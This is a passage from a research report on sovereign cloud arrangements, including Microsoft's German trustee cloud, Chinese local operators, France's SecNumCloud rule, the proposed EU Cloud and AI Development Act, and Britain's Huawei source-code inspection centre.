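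These customers got a less complete version of Azure. Only Azure was ready on opening day, and the office programs and customer-management software were due during 2017. According to a Microsoft blog for users of the German cloud, backup and disaster recovery arrived in May 2017, more than seven months after the opening, and alerts from the monitoring service arrived in August. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* warned developers that some services might be missing and that others needed different settings, so they should review any code written for the global version.

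Separation also made more work for administrators. Petri's *Changes to Azure Germany Operations* explains that a company could not add the German cloud to its existing Azure account and had to manage a second account. Because of the shared index, a company's internet domain could exist in the German cloud or the global one, but not both. Resellers also needed separate accounts, and Microsoft sent them to special portals for routine tasks such as resetting a password.

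The most damaging figures come from the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, as quoted by Nextcloud. The newspaper reported that the service cost 25 per cent more than ordinary cloud computing, and its sources said Microsoft had lost more than 100 million euros. It also reported that servers went down regularly, system updates were often impossible, and companies trying to connect securely to Asian subsidiaries or overseas databases suffered delays and crashes. Nextcloud was offering its own product to the stranded customers, so it had a strong incentive to quote the worst passages.

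The price premium is the figure most open to doubt. The blogger mstechguru (2017) found the German regions only "a little bit higher" in price than Microsoft's regions in Ireland and the Netherlands, though the premium may have varied by service or changed over time. The complaints about connections abroad are easier to believe, because a network built to keep data inside Germany would hinder a company with offices in Asia.

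### Why too few customers came

In August 2018 Microsoft explained that customers' needs had shifted and that isolation limited the "flexibility and consistency" they wanted. It had already announced two new German regions, which would store data in Germany but connect fully to its global network, with no trustee. Saying that needs had "shifted" conveniently implies that the product once met them, but the rest of the explanation fits the record. Microsoft had to install and support every new feature separately in the German copy, with outside approval of certificates and supervision of its engineers, and it could spread the costs over only a few customers. A higher price and missing features would then have kept other customers away, which gave Microsoft less reason to add features.

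Demand was weaker than the public debate had suggested. The German cloud was optional, and Microsoft told European customers at the launch that they could keep using its other regions. Petri reports hearing from German colleagues that "buy German" had little appeal in places such as Frankfurt, where business is international. When the ordinary German regions opened, Microsoft named Deutsche Telekom itself among the companies that relied on its cloud.

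In *Azure Germany Learning* (2019), the German IT practitioner geco2 takes this argument further, claiming that the trustee had solved the data-protection problem perfectly, so its failure proves that data protection was never what kept German companies out of the cloud. On this view, companies cited privacy to hide their difficulty in reorganising old systems and habits. That is probably true of some companies, but the trustee's failure does not prove it. Customers could have cared about American access and still refused to accept a higher price, fewer features and frequent outages. The failure does show that concern about foreign access expressed in surveys and speeches is a poor guide to how much customers will give up to avoid it.

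The same blogger reports that the more or less official explanation was poor selling by T-Systems. T-Systems had mixed incentives, because it also sold its own Open Telekom Cloud, and its parent wanted to more than double its cloud revenue by the end of 2018. However, better selling would not have fixed the outages or supplied the missing features, and geco2 also blames Microsoft for investing too little in them. The failure does not seem to have damaged the companies' relationship, since Deutsche Telekom later agreed to a broader partnership with Microsoft.

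Another possible cause is the GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, three months before Microsoft closed the service to new customers. A single set of European rules, backed by large fines, may have persuaded compliance officers that an ordinary European region was good enough. Microsoft promised that its new German regions would help customers meet these rules and that it would seek C5 certification for them. But it did not name the GDPR as a reason for the change, and the regulation does not stop an American court from issuing an order. The GDPR probably made the new regions easier to sell, but that does not mean it caused the trustee service to fail.

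The CLOUD Act is the least convincing explanation. Nextcloud speculates, without offering evidence, that after the Act passed in March 2018, Microsoft felt less pressure to protect privacy or came under pressure not to. But Microsoft announced its two ordinary German regions that same month, so it must have begun planning them before the Act passed.

If anything, the CLOUD Act should have helped the trustee. Microsoft had won its case over data stored in Ireland in July 2016, two months before the German cloud opened. Other American courts ruled the opposite way in cases about Google's cloud, but customers of Microsoft's Irish region had some reason to think American warrants could not reach their data. For most of the time it sold the German cloud, Microsoft was therefore charging extra for protection that its cheaper regions also seemed to offer. The CLOUD Act removed that protection from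 the cheaper regions, yet Microsoft stopped selling the German cloud five months later.

### Would it have held up against an American order?

Cherry warned in 2015 that no American or European court had tested the trustee model. No public ruling seems to have followed before the service closed, so the best evidence is legal argument.

Schwartz thinks Microsoft would have had a strong defence under the CLOUD Act's test of possession, custody or control, because it could not obtain the data without permission from a company it did not own. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* distinguishes legal from day-to-day control, and Microsoft had given up much of both. Its agreement with T-Systems forbade it to look at the data except for a few operational purposes, and its engineers could not access the data without help.

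*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* takes a stricter view, arguing that access restrictions do not protect a parent company that can in practice cause the data to be produced. Microsoft could have asked T-Systems for the data, but T-Systems had no duty to grant access in response to an American warrant. If T-Systems refused, Microsoft would have had to rewrite its own software to get past the trustee, and the FBI's dispute with Apple had not settled whether a judge may order that. Schwartz's prediction therefore looks sound for an ordinary warrant, but less certain if the government had been willing to demand changes to the software.

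American investigators could instead have pursued T-Systems, which clearly had custody, but they would first have needed jurisdiction over it. Its parent also controlled the mobile operator T-Mobile US, which may have given American officials some leverage over the group but would not automatically have given an American court authority over T-Systems. Schwartz expects that T-Systems would have called itself a mere caretaker. Unlike a bank's account records, which are partly the bank's own business documents, the files a trustee holds belong entirely to its customers. The judge would then have weighed the American interest in the data against German law. It would often have been simpler to ask the German authorities for help under a treaty, since T-Systems had to obey German orders.

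Schwartz also thought that a directive under American surveillance law would probably fail, because neither Microsoft's German company nor T-Systems handled the communications in the United States or counted as an American provider. This is the weaker part of his analysis, because the American parent company supplied the software and a directive might have required it to make changes. Forrester's note on the launch, *Microsoft and T-Systems Find Innovative Solution To Address Customer Data Privacy Concerns*, said that the trustee was not a defence against NSA snooping, which journalists had asked about. The trustee protected data against legal orders, but only T-Systems' ordinary security protected it against spying.

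The absence of a known court case is weak evidence that the design worked. Prosecutors may not have sought an order because they expected it to fail. They may also have had no interest in the few organisations that used the service, or they may have obtained what they needed through German courts. Any surveillance directive would have been secret. The trustee model has a good legal argument behind it, but it is not known to have withstood a government demand.

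Microsoft could end the protection on its own. From August 2018 it gave existing customers security updates but no new services, and in September 2020 it gave them thirteen months' notice of the closure. T-Systems could guard the data only while Microsoft supplied Azure. Customers who moved to the new German regions kept their data in Germany but lost the trustee, so American authorities could now send an order for that data directly to Microsoft. Deutsche Telekom's *Data protection and data stewardship in Microsoft online services* states that the trustee model existed only in Microsoft Cloud Germany and is no longer possible for the global service.

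## Which clouds run by local companies have lasted, and why?

A Chinese company began running Microsoft's Azure cloud in China in 2014, and Microsoft was planning to expand the service there in 2021, the same year it closed its German cloud. Amazon and Apple also rely on Chinese operators, and those arrangements have lasted too. Local companies in Europe also run clouds on American software, but most of these are too new to count as durable.

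Clouds run by local companies have so far lasted best where the law took the cheaper, ordinary version of the same product off the market. But China is the only long-running example, and its arrangement makes customers' data easier for the host state to reach.

### China's local operators

China regulates cloud computing as a telecoms business, and for years foreign-owned companies could not in practice get the licence. An American supplier that wanted to sell cloud services from Chinese data centres had to license its technology to a Chinese company, which ran the machines and signed the contracts with customers. In 2024 the government began a trial that lifts the limits on foreign ownership of data-centre businesses in a few places, including parts of Beijing and Shanghai. By then the American companies had long since built their Chinese services around local partners.

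Microsoft's partner in China, 21Vianet, operates a physically separate copy of Azure with its own accounts and web addresses. When 21Vianet needs help from Microsoft's engineers with a fault, it supervises them. Microsoft writes the software and its updates. Some features reach China late or never, as happened in Germany.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has two partners in China. Sinnet runs its Beijing region and NWCD runs its region in Ningxia, in the north-west. In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy the Beijing region's physical equipment for up to two billion yuan, then about $300 million. Amazon said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology. Amazon kept the intellectual property, so it could still be the only company able to develop the service after selling the equipment.

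A company owned by the Guizhou provincial government has operated Apple's iCloud, which stores personal data, for users in mainland China since February 2018. Apple has kept those users' encryption keys in China. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that Apple had made the Guizhou company the legal owner of the data. American law generally forbids American companies to give the content of messages directly to foreign police, but Chinese authorities could now demand it from the Guizhou company. Apple replied that it controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security.

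In all three cases the host state has authority over the operator, which must assist Chinese intelligence under the law described earlier. The operators give some protection against the United States, since they are independent licensees and hold the data themselves. But 21Vianet's parent company is listed on Nasdaq, which gives American regulators some leverage over it.

Customers put up with the missing features because they have no better way to use Azure or AWS inside China. A multinational company that has built its software on Azure may need servers in China because of local data rules, or because connections across the border are slow and filtered. Microsoft's German customers, by contrast, could use its data centres in Ireland or the Netherlands. Chinese law protects 21Vianet from having to compete with an ordinary Microsoft region in China, but it does not force anyone to buy Azure,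 and most Chinese companies use Alibaba or another domestic supplier.

The gap has been larger for AI. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models, but only through Azure data centres outside the country. Their requests therefore had to go outside the locally operated cloud, which never held the models' weights.

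### France's ownership rule

France created demand for local operators through SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. Since 2022 it has included protection against foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single company from outside the EU may hold at most 24 per cent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such companies together at most 39 per cent. If the provider uses a foreign company's technology, that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.

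The certificate is voluntary for providers, but since 2021 government policy has steered ministries with sensitive data towards qualified services. A May 2024 law went further by requiring state bodies that use a private cloud to protect especially sensitive data from non-EU authorities. A French company with a licence for American software can qualify for the certificate, but a wholly owned American subsidiary cannot, however good its security.

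S3NS was built to meet this rule. It is a joint venture majority-owned by the defence company Thales, with Google holding a minority stake, and it runs Google's cloud software on separate machines in France. Its main service, PREMI3NS, obtained the qualification in December 2025. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) reports that the service had to meet 276 requirements in 15 areas of security. *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, from the online directory Cloud Landscape, describes an all-French staff and a staging process, controlled by Thales, that every update passes through before installation. Google Cloud tells customers that the partner bills them and that their usage does not appear in Google's own console.

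Bleu offers Microsoft's products in a similar way. The telecoms company Orange and the IT services company Capgemini each own half of it, so Microsoft has no shares. In its merger review, the European Commission found that Microsoft would license Azure to Bleu exclusively, but only for operators of vital or essential services in France. Microsoft thus limited the protected product to customers with a special need for it, and everyone else still had to buy ordinary Azure.

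Bleu has taken longer than planned to obtain SecNumCloud qualification. Orange (2024) announced that Bleu aimed to have it in 2025, but ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later gave the expected date as the first half of 2026.

### Delos and Amazon's European cloud

In Germany, a subsidiary of the software company SAP runs Delos, which supplies Azure and Microsoft 365 to public bodies. Germany has no ownership cap like France's, but its federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has set requirements for cloud platforms that serve the government. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, the BSI also monitors and controls traffic leaving the service, including the technical reports that software sends to its maker. No state agency had a comparable check on the German trustee.

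Delos is also late. Delos Cloud (2024) promised basic Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025 and Microsoft's office programs in the second half. BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* reports that the Stuttgart state theatre began piloting the office programs in May 2026. Other pilot customers include a federal employment body and a finance and technology project in North Rhine-Westphalia.

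Amazon kept ownership of its AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which it opened in Brandenburg in January 2026 with a planned investment of €7.8 billion. The cloud is separate from Amazon's other regions and has its own accounts, billing and network of German companies. EU residents run it, and Amazon plans to move to a staff of only EU citizens. The employees have a copy of the source code so that they could maintain the service if it lost contact with the rest of Amazon. But Amazon owns the German companies, and the Cologne scholars thought an American court could reach even a carefully separated subsidiary through its parent.

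| Cloud | Owner | Who runs it | Who supplies updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in China | 21Vianet's parent company | 21Vianet, which supervises any help from Microsoft | Microsoft |
| AWS in China | Sinnet and NWCD | Sinnet in Beijing, NWCD in Ningxia | Amazon |
| iCloud in China | Guizhou's provincial government | The Guizhou company, with Apple | Apple |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as minority shareholder | S3NS's French staff | Google, through S3NS's checks |
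| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini, half each | Bleu | Microsoft |
| Delos | SAP | Delos and its German partners | Microsoft |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's German companies | Amazon |

Every cloud in the table depends on an American company for its updates. The local operators differ mainly in how much they can inspect or refuse, and in whether the American company also has influence as a shareholder.

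### Customers, prices and AI models

Some of the most prominent customers are the clouds' owners. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* says the group has chosen S3NS for its own IT and sensitive engineering. Orange Business, the part of Orange that serves companies, is moving 70 per cent of its IT infrastructure to Bleu. These are real commitments, but owners have reasons to use their own product that outside buyers don't have.

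Converge Digest reports that Orange Business, Bleu's co-owner, reviewed more than 400 of its applications, then assigned the less sensitive ones to Bleu and kept critical data on its own platform, Cloud Avenue. Bleu was still working towards its qualification at the time, while a version of Cloud Avenue was obtaining one, so the choice may reflect certification more than doubts about Microsoft's software.

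The clearest price figures are for Delos. heise online's *Delos* reports a premium of 10 to 20 per cent over Microsoft's public cloud, and Hackmann, a market analyst, puts it at around 15 per cent. Both figures are below the 25 per cent that *Handelsblatt* reported for the German trustee. Hackmann still doubts that many companies will pay the premium, especially if political tensions ease. Delos depends less on those companies because it focuses on the public sector, though public bodies such as cities and theatres also have budgets to keep to.

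The gap in services has narrowed since the trustee's time. Thales says S3NS has more managed services (ready-made tools, such as databases, that the provider maintains) than any other SecNumCloud-qualified offering. Thales was due to run SAP's business software on S3NS in the second half of 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *SAP and S3NS accelerate trusted cloud in France with Thales*. Amazon's sovereign cloud opened with about 90 services, well under half the number AWS offers worldwide.

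AI models have been slower to arrive. In March 2026, Patience listed the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, among the new services on S3NS's 18-month roadmap, so customers buying Google's cloud from S3NS could not assume they would also get Google's best models. Amazon included Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in its sovereign cloud from the start, but offers fewer models there than in its main regions.

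The most ambitious plan is "OpenAI for Germany", which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025. It would bring OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos in 2026, and SAP said it would expand the service to 4,000 AI chips. This is close to the three-state case, except that Germany is both the host and the client state. OpenAI would have to let its weights run on machines that a German company operates, an arrangement that Chinese customers of Azure were never offered.

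### The criteria the EU dropped

France tried to extend its approach to the whole EU. Since 2019, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been drafting a common certificate for cloud services, EUCS. The May 2023 draft, *EUCS Cloud Services Certification Scheme*, had an annex on protecting European data against unlawful access. To reach the highest level, a provider would have needed to have its headquarters in the EU and be free from foreign control, much as SecNumCloud requires.

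France, Italy and Spain supported these criteria. The Netherlands and several other member states feared higher costs and less choice, and American trade groups called the criteria discriminatory. A March 2024 draft replaced them with a request that providers disclose where they were based and which foreign laws applied to them. Orange, Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and other European companies objected unsuccessfully. The European Commission confirmed in June 2026 that the EU had still not adopted the scheme and that work on it would resume.

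Deutsche Telekom's objection is a little awkward, since it had been the trustee's parent company and was later a customer of Microsoft's ordinary German regions. But the objection made commercial sense, because Deutsche Telekom sells protection from foreign law and gains when a certificate requires it.

By 2026 the Commission had concluded that ownership criteria did not belong in technical certification. A certificate can show that a service resists hackers, but an American company may have to obey an order from American authorities however secure its service is. The Commission therefore put these criteria into a separate law about what governments may buy.

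### Four levels in the 2026 proposal

The European Commission published the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The Commission argues that the market has not corrected Europe's dependence, noting that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out criteria for four "Union assurance levels", all of which normally require the servers to be in the EU.

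| Level | Can a foreign-owned provider qualify? | Staff and support | Rules on foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, by assessing itself | Support can come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Few |
| 2 | Yes, if an auditor accepts that its owner's government cannot read data or disrupt the service | In the EU; customers can ask for EU citizens | Source-code audits of security-relevant parts, blocks on remote tampering, a plan for replacing the supplier |
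| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens | As at level 2 |
| 4 | No | EU citizens | No foreign company may control how the software develops |

Even at level 1, a foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds from the public sector but not American ones.

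Level 2 requires a foreign-owned provider to have measures that prevent its owner's government from accessing customer data, disrupting the service or making the provider apply sanctions. Read literally, this requirement is almost impossible to meet for a subsidiary that its parent can restructure or close. Much will depend on what auditors accept as sufficient "measures". A lenient auditor could pass the AWS European Sovereign Cloud because it has separate staff and source code, but a strict one could ask what would happen if Amazon received a lawful order to shut it down.

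For level 3, the Commission can approve only foreign countries that meet six conditions. Among other things, a country must have no measures that could compel a cloud provider to degrade or interrupt a service, or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would struggle to meet these requirements. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* notes that the June 2026 cut-off came nine days after the Commission presented its plans.

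S3NS, Bleu and Delos have European majority owners and could aim for level 3 without such an approval. According to a note on the audit evidence, joint ventures with a foreign company can qualify, apparently at that level. But auditors must examine every owner with at least 5 per cent, as well as commercial ties that give a supplier as much influence as shares would. The proposal's example of such ties is a very important long-term supply agreement combined with "structural links". S3NS comes close to fitting that example, since it depends on Google's software and Google is a shareholder. Bleu depends just as heavily on Microsoft, but Microsoft has no stake in it.

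None of the three could currently reach level 4, because Google or Microsoft decides how the software develops. An all-European provider could reach it with American chips, since the criteria don't cover hardware. The Commission's own tender framework, described earlier, does require European chips at its top level.

The levels also don't cover the AI model. The proposal counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service but explicitly excludes the system itself and its underlying model. A ministry could apparently run an American or Chinese model on a level 4 cloud without affecting the rating. The rating would show who can reach the servers, but not whether anyone had altered the model's weights. This is a serious gap, though a ministry can add its own requirements for the model.

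### Who would have to buy

The criteria matter commercially because the proposal would require all public bodies to use clouds that meet at least level 1. Within a year of the law entering into force, each member state would assess which public activities help preserve public order in fields such as defence, policing, justice and energy, and assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4. If an assessment required a public body to change clouds, it would have at most 12 months to do so. The Commission could overrule a level it considered too low.

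Public bodies could depart from the rules if no recognised service met their need, if a similar tender within the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The text does not define "disproportionately", and if officials judged Delos's extra 10 to 20 per cent to be disproportionate, the duty would create few customers.

Supporters argue that the state should use its purchasing power to create a market that private buyers will not create alone. The Commission expects companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the European digital-security industry, supports the levels and wants them kept strict. It also asks for providers to be reassessed regularly, since their ownership or supply chain can change after they pass an audit.

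Others think the proposal is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Kristina Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build a European alternative, partly because it treats dependence on foreign companies as an information-security risk. The purchasing rules support their concern. A public body outside the "public order" fields needs only level 1, and an American subsidiary with European servers could declare that it meets this level. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

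Opponents, mostly from outside the EU, worry about losing access to the market and call the proposal discriminatory, according to a November 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service. In the earlier EUCS dispute, American industry groups argued that a company's nationality is a poor measure of its security and that shutting out the largest suppliers would leave European customers with worse products. They also pointed to the EU's commitments under world trade rules on government purchasing. The Commission relies on an exception in those rules for measures needed to protect public order, which is why "public order" appears so often in its text.

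The argument about security is partly right, but it doesn't address the worry about jurisdiction. A small European provider may be easier to hack than Amazon, so a ministry that moves to one could lower the risk of a legal order while raising the risk of a breach. The proposal tries to cover both risks by requiring a cybersecurity certificate from level 2 upwards, though it has to rely on national schemes until the EU has its own.

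The Act is not yet law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on the European Parliament's work on it on 11 November, and the Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text. The Act's rules would apply a year after it enters into force, so the purchasing duty is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

### Does compulsion keep a wall standing?

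The best evidence that competition from a vendor's own regions affects whether a locally run cloud lasts comes from Microsoft's two early ones, in Germany and China. Both were separate copies of Azure with missing features and a local company controlling access. The German cloud competed with cheaper Microsoft regions nearby and stopped taking new customers within two years. The Chinese cloud had no such competition and is still running after more than twelve years.

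Two other differences could explain part of the result. The Chinese market is much larger, and many foreign companies need servers there regardless of the law on ownership. Microsoft also bore the costs itself in Germany, while in China they fall on 21Vianet, which operates the service as its own business and so has a strong reason to keep it running.

The newer European clouds fit the hypothesis but cannot yet confirm it. S3NS has been selling a qualified service for only a year. The French clouds have a defined group of buyers because government policy and the 2024 law steer those buyers towards SecNumCloud. Delos has no equally firm rule behind it and is still largely in its pilot stage. The hypothesis predicts that the French clouds would be ahead of Delos, but technical delays could also explain the difference.

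Amazon's sovereign cloud may not be a counterexample, even though Amazon committed billions to it without a law requiring it. When Amazon announced it in October 2023, the EU was still considering ownership criteria for its cloud certificate, so Amazon may have been investing to head off stricter rules or to be ready for them. The investment shows that a supplier expects demand, but not whether customers will keep paying if the rules turn out to be mild.

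Compulsion also does not guarantee that buyers will choose licensed American software. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts from its sovereign-cloud tender, worth up to €180 million in total. The Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three went to providers that develop their own technology, which reached level 3 on the tender's scale. The fourth went to a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, which uses S3NS alongside the French AI developer Mistral and reached level 2, the minimum. TechRepublic's *EU Funds Sovereign Cloud Infrastructure with €180 Million Contract* presents the fourth award as proof that the Commission is pragmatic about what "sovereign" means.

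Clouds like S3NS therefore depend on moderately strict rules. If a government's requirements are too loose, an ordinary American region or Amazon's sovereign cloud will meet them at a lower price or with more features. If it requires European control of the software, only European developers can bid. The proposed level 3 would give the licensed clouds a protected market, and its exact wording probably matters more to their survival than their engineering.

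### What American law can still reach

If a cloud's owner and operator are both local, an American warrant served on Google or Microsoft should produce little data, subject to the licence terms discussed earlier. This protects data better than the German trustee arrangement did, because Microsoft ran the trustee's data centres and needed only permission to look inside.

US officials could put commercial pressure on the European owners, and no ownership cap prevents that. Thales, SAP, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States, and the Greenberg Traurig lawyers warned against such ties. SAP's shares trade in New York, and Thales sells equipment to the American armed forces. As with Deutsche Telekom's American mobile business, these ties do not automatically give a US court authority over the European company.

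Updates are the main remaining way to read or alter what is on the cloud, as they were with the German trustee. S3NS's staging process gives its engineers a chance to catch an update that contacts an unknown server. They are much less likely to catch a subtle weakness, among millions of lines of code, that an intelligence service could later use to break in.

The outside evidence is better than it was for the trustee. ANSSI and the BSI are state agencies with technical staff, and they set or check the requirements. The proposed EU law would give auditors the right to examine source code. It would also require a foreign-owned provider seeking recognition to record foreign demands and tell the public body about each one, though telling it could conflict with an American secrecy order. A ministry would still have to trust the agencies and auditors, since it cannot repeat their inspections.

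American export controls can affect even a cloud with no American shareholders, because they apply to American software after it has left the country. The US government could forbid Microsoft to supply Delos or Bleu with updates, and it could claim that using the existing copy without permission breaks American law. SAP and Microsoft have tried to prepare for this. Under an agreement described in Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*, Delos may use the necessary Microsoft code to keep serving customers if foreign sanctions cut off access. Microsoft has also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The agreement's value depends on whether Delos can get a complete copy of the code without Microsoft's help once an order is in force, and whether its engineers can maintain software they did not write.

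## What happened when governments inspected foreign technology themselves?

Britain went further than the French and German agencies that oversee clouds built on American software. For a decade, engineers with high security clearance examined source code from the Chinese company Huawei for the British government. TikTok offered the United States a similar arrangement, with the American company Oracle as inspector, and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky let outsiders read its code.

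Inspectors were good at finding faults and could often trace where data went. They could not establish whether a company would obey its home state in future, which was what worried governments most. Britain is removing Huawei from its 5G networks, the United States has banned Kaspersky's software, and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, has given up majority ownership of the app's American business.

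### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, came to direct its work. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the centre's staff of about 40 needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it.

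Because Huawei was thus paying its own inspectors, the government set up the oversight board in 2014 to guard against undue influence. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence every year. Its audit for 2019 found that three reports had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the phone companies formally received them. All three concerned low-impact flaws, and the centre changed its reporting system to prevent a repeat.

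The centre aimed to evaluate every relevant Huawei product in British networks at least once every two years. In 2019 it evaluated 42 individual products and four larger network set-ups. When engineers found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw mattered nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei while Britain protected itself, as they did once in 2019.

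Most of the flaws were basic, such as factory-set passwords, weak cryptography and programs an attacker could crash by sending malformed data. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line broadband. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off a layer of defences. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

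In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was still satisfied that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei. By 2018 it would give "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, and it repeated that verdict in its next two reports. The centre kept finding serious faults, and Huawei could not show that it was changing how it wrote software. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on this change, but the NCSC had not seen a credible plan. The NCSC said it could offer limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the faults fairly well understood.

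The verdict is a poor guide to how Huawei compared with its rivals. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the defence think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain may have scrutinised Huawei more than any other supplier, and the government published no comparable reports on Ericsson or Nokia. The inspections also could not rule out a deliberate back door. A planted flaw can look just like a careless one, so code full of careless errors is a good place for an intelligence service to hide one.

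### Matching the source code to the software in use

The inspectors also had to show that the code they were reading matched what the phone companies were running. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. If Huawei had given the centre one version and the phone companies another, finding no problems in the centre's version would not have shown that the phone companies' version was safe.

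The natural way to test the software is to have inspectors compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary in the network. The centre called a match "binary equivalence". But two builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, because a compiler may record the time, the names of folders or the order in which it processed files. Inspectors therefore need the supplier's exact compiler, settings and outside components, and an explanation for any differences that remain.

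The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters sent only the code for features British phone companies had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the tools to build it. The centre had matched one product by the 2018 review and eight product builds by the end of 2019. The NCSC, quoted by the telecoms news site Commsrisk, aimed to routinely check every version in British networks. The centre was far from that goal, partly because Huawei kept so many versions. Four phone companies used five versions of the same 5G base station, and each version needed its own analysis. Huawei then promised matching binaries for all official releases of its British network products from December 2020.

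Even with an exact match, inspectors still have to trust the compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a doctored compiler could add a back door to a program whose source code was clean.

An inspector can quickly check that two copies of an AI model's weights are identical, and remote attestation may help show which copy is running. Confirming that the weights came from the training program and data the company disclosed is much harder. The inspector would have to repeat the training, at enormous cost for a leading model, and small differences in how chips round numbers could still produce different weights.

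### How American sanctions undid the British arrangement

In January 2020 the NCSC still thought Britain could manage the risk. Its guidance (NCSC, 2020) advised phone companies to keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit them to 35 per cent of the rest of a 5G or full-fibre network. The NCSC classed Huawei as high risk partly because of the company's poor engineering, Chinese cyber attacks on Britain and the Chinese intelligence law described earlier.

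That May the United States tightened its sanctions so that chip manufacturers anywhere would need an American licence to use American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar chips or create its own design tools, and that inspectors might never gain confidence in the results. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on an American trade blacklist, so Huawei apparently could no longer send it equipment or designs affected by the sanctions. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running.

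By then the British government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. On 14 July 2020 it announced that phone companies would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Telecoms Tech News (2020) quoted Huawei's spokesman Ed Brewster, who called the decision disappointing and warned of higher bills and a wider digital divide. Huawei also said the decision was about American trade policy, not security.

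Huawei had a fair point about the timing, since the NCSC says it changed its advice because of the sanctions. But the sanctions created a real security problem by making future products harder to inspect. The NCSC was less worried about equipment already in use, and warned that quickly replacing a large part of the national networks would be more dangerous than keeping it.

Britain and Huawei both wanted the inspections to continue as before, but the United States made that impossible. The same could happen to inspections of an AI deployment if they depended on American chips or software.

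According to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), which covers the centre's tenth year, Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020 and supplied eight product builds that met the matching requirement. But the overall quality of its software had not improved.

### Project Texas

TikTok proposed making the inspector part of the process that delivered its software. In 2020 President Trump issued orders to ban the app and make ByteDance sell it. Neither took effect, and TikTok negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The company called its plan Project Texas. Perault and Sacks (2023), who attended a briefing by TikTok executives, give the fullest early account in *Project Texas*. TikTok had helped fund the research centre that Perault directed. The account describes what the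 company promised, not what anyone had verified.

TikTok began by creating a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), in July 2022. It would employ everyone who handled American users' data, worked on the software behind the American service or moderated its content. Only US citizens and permanent residents could work there, and the government could reject candidates. TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors and CFIUS would review them. The board would report to CFIUS, not ByteDance.

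The American service would run entirely in Oracle's cloud, behind gateways that controlled traffic in both directions. A TikTok official told CyberScoop that only data CFIUS had permitted could pass through them. Some data still had to leave the country. For instance, an American's video needs to reach viewers abroad, and if she deletes it, TikTok has to send an instruction to delete the foreign copies.

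Oracle and a second inspector, approved by CFIUS, would read all the source code in "transparency centers", so that TikTok did not have to hand over a copy. Oracle would then digitally sign the approved code, and code without its signature would not run. According to a TikTok submission to Maryland's legislature, Oracle would also compile the phone app and send it to the app stores. This addressed the problem that had held up the British centre for years, because the inspector itself would produce the binary that people used.

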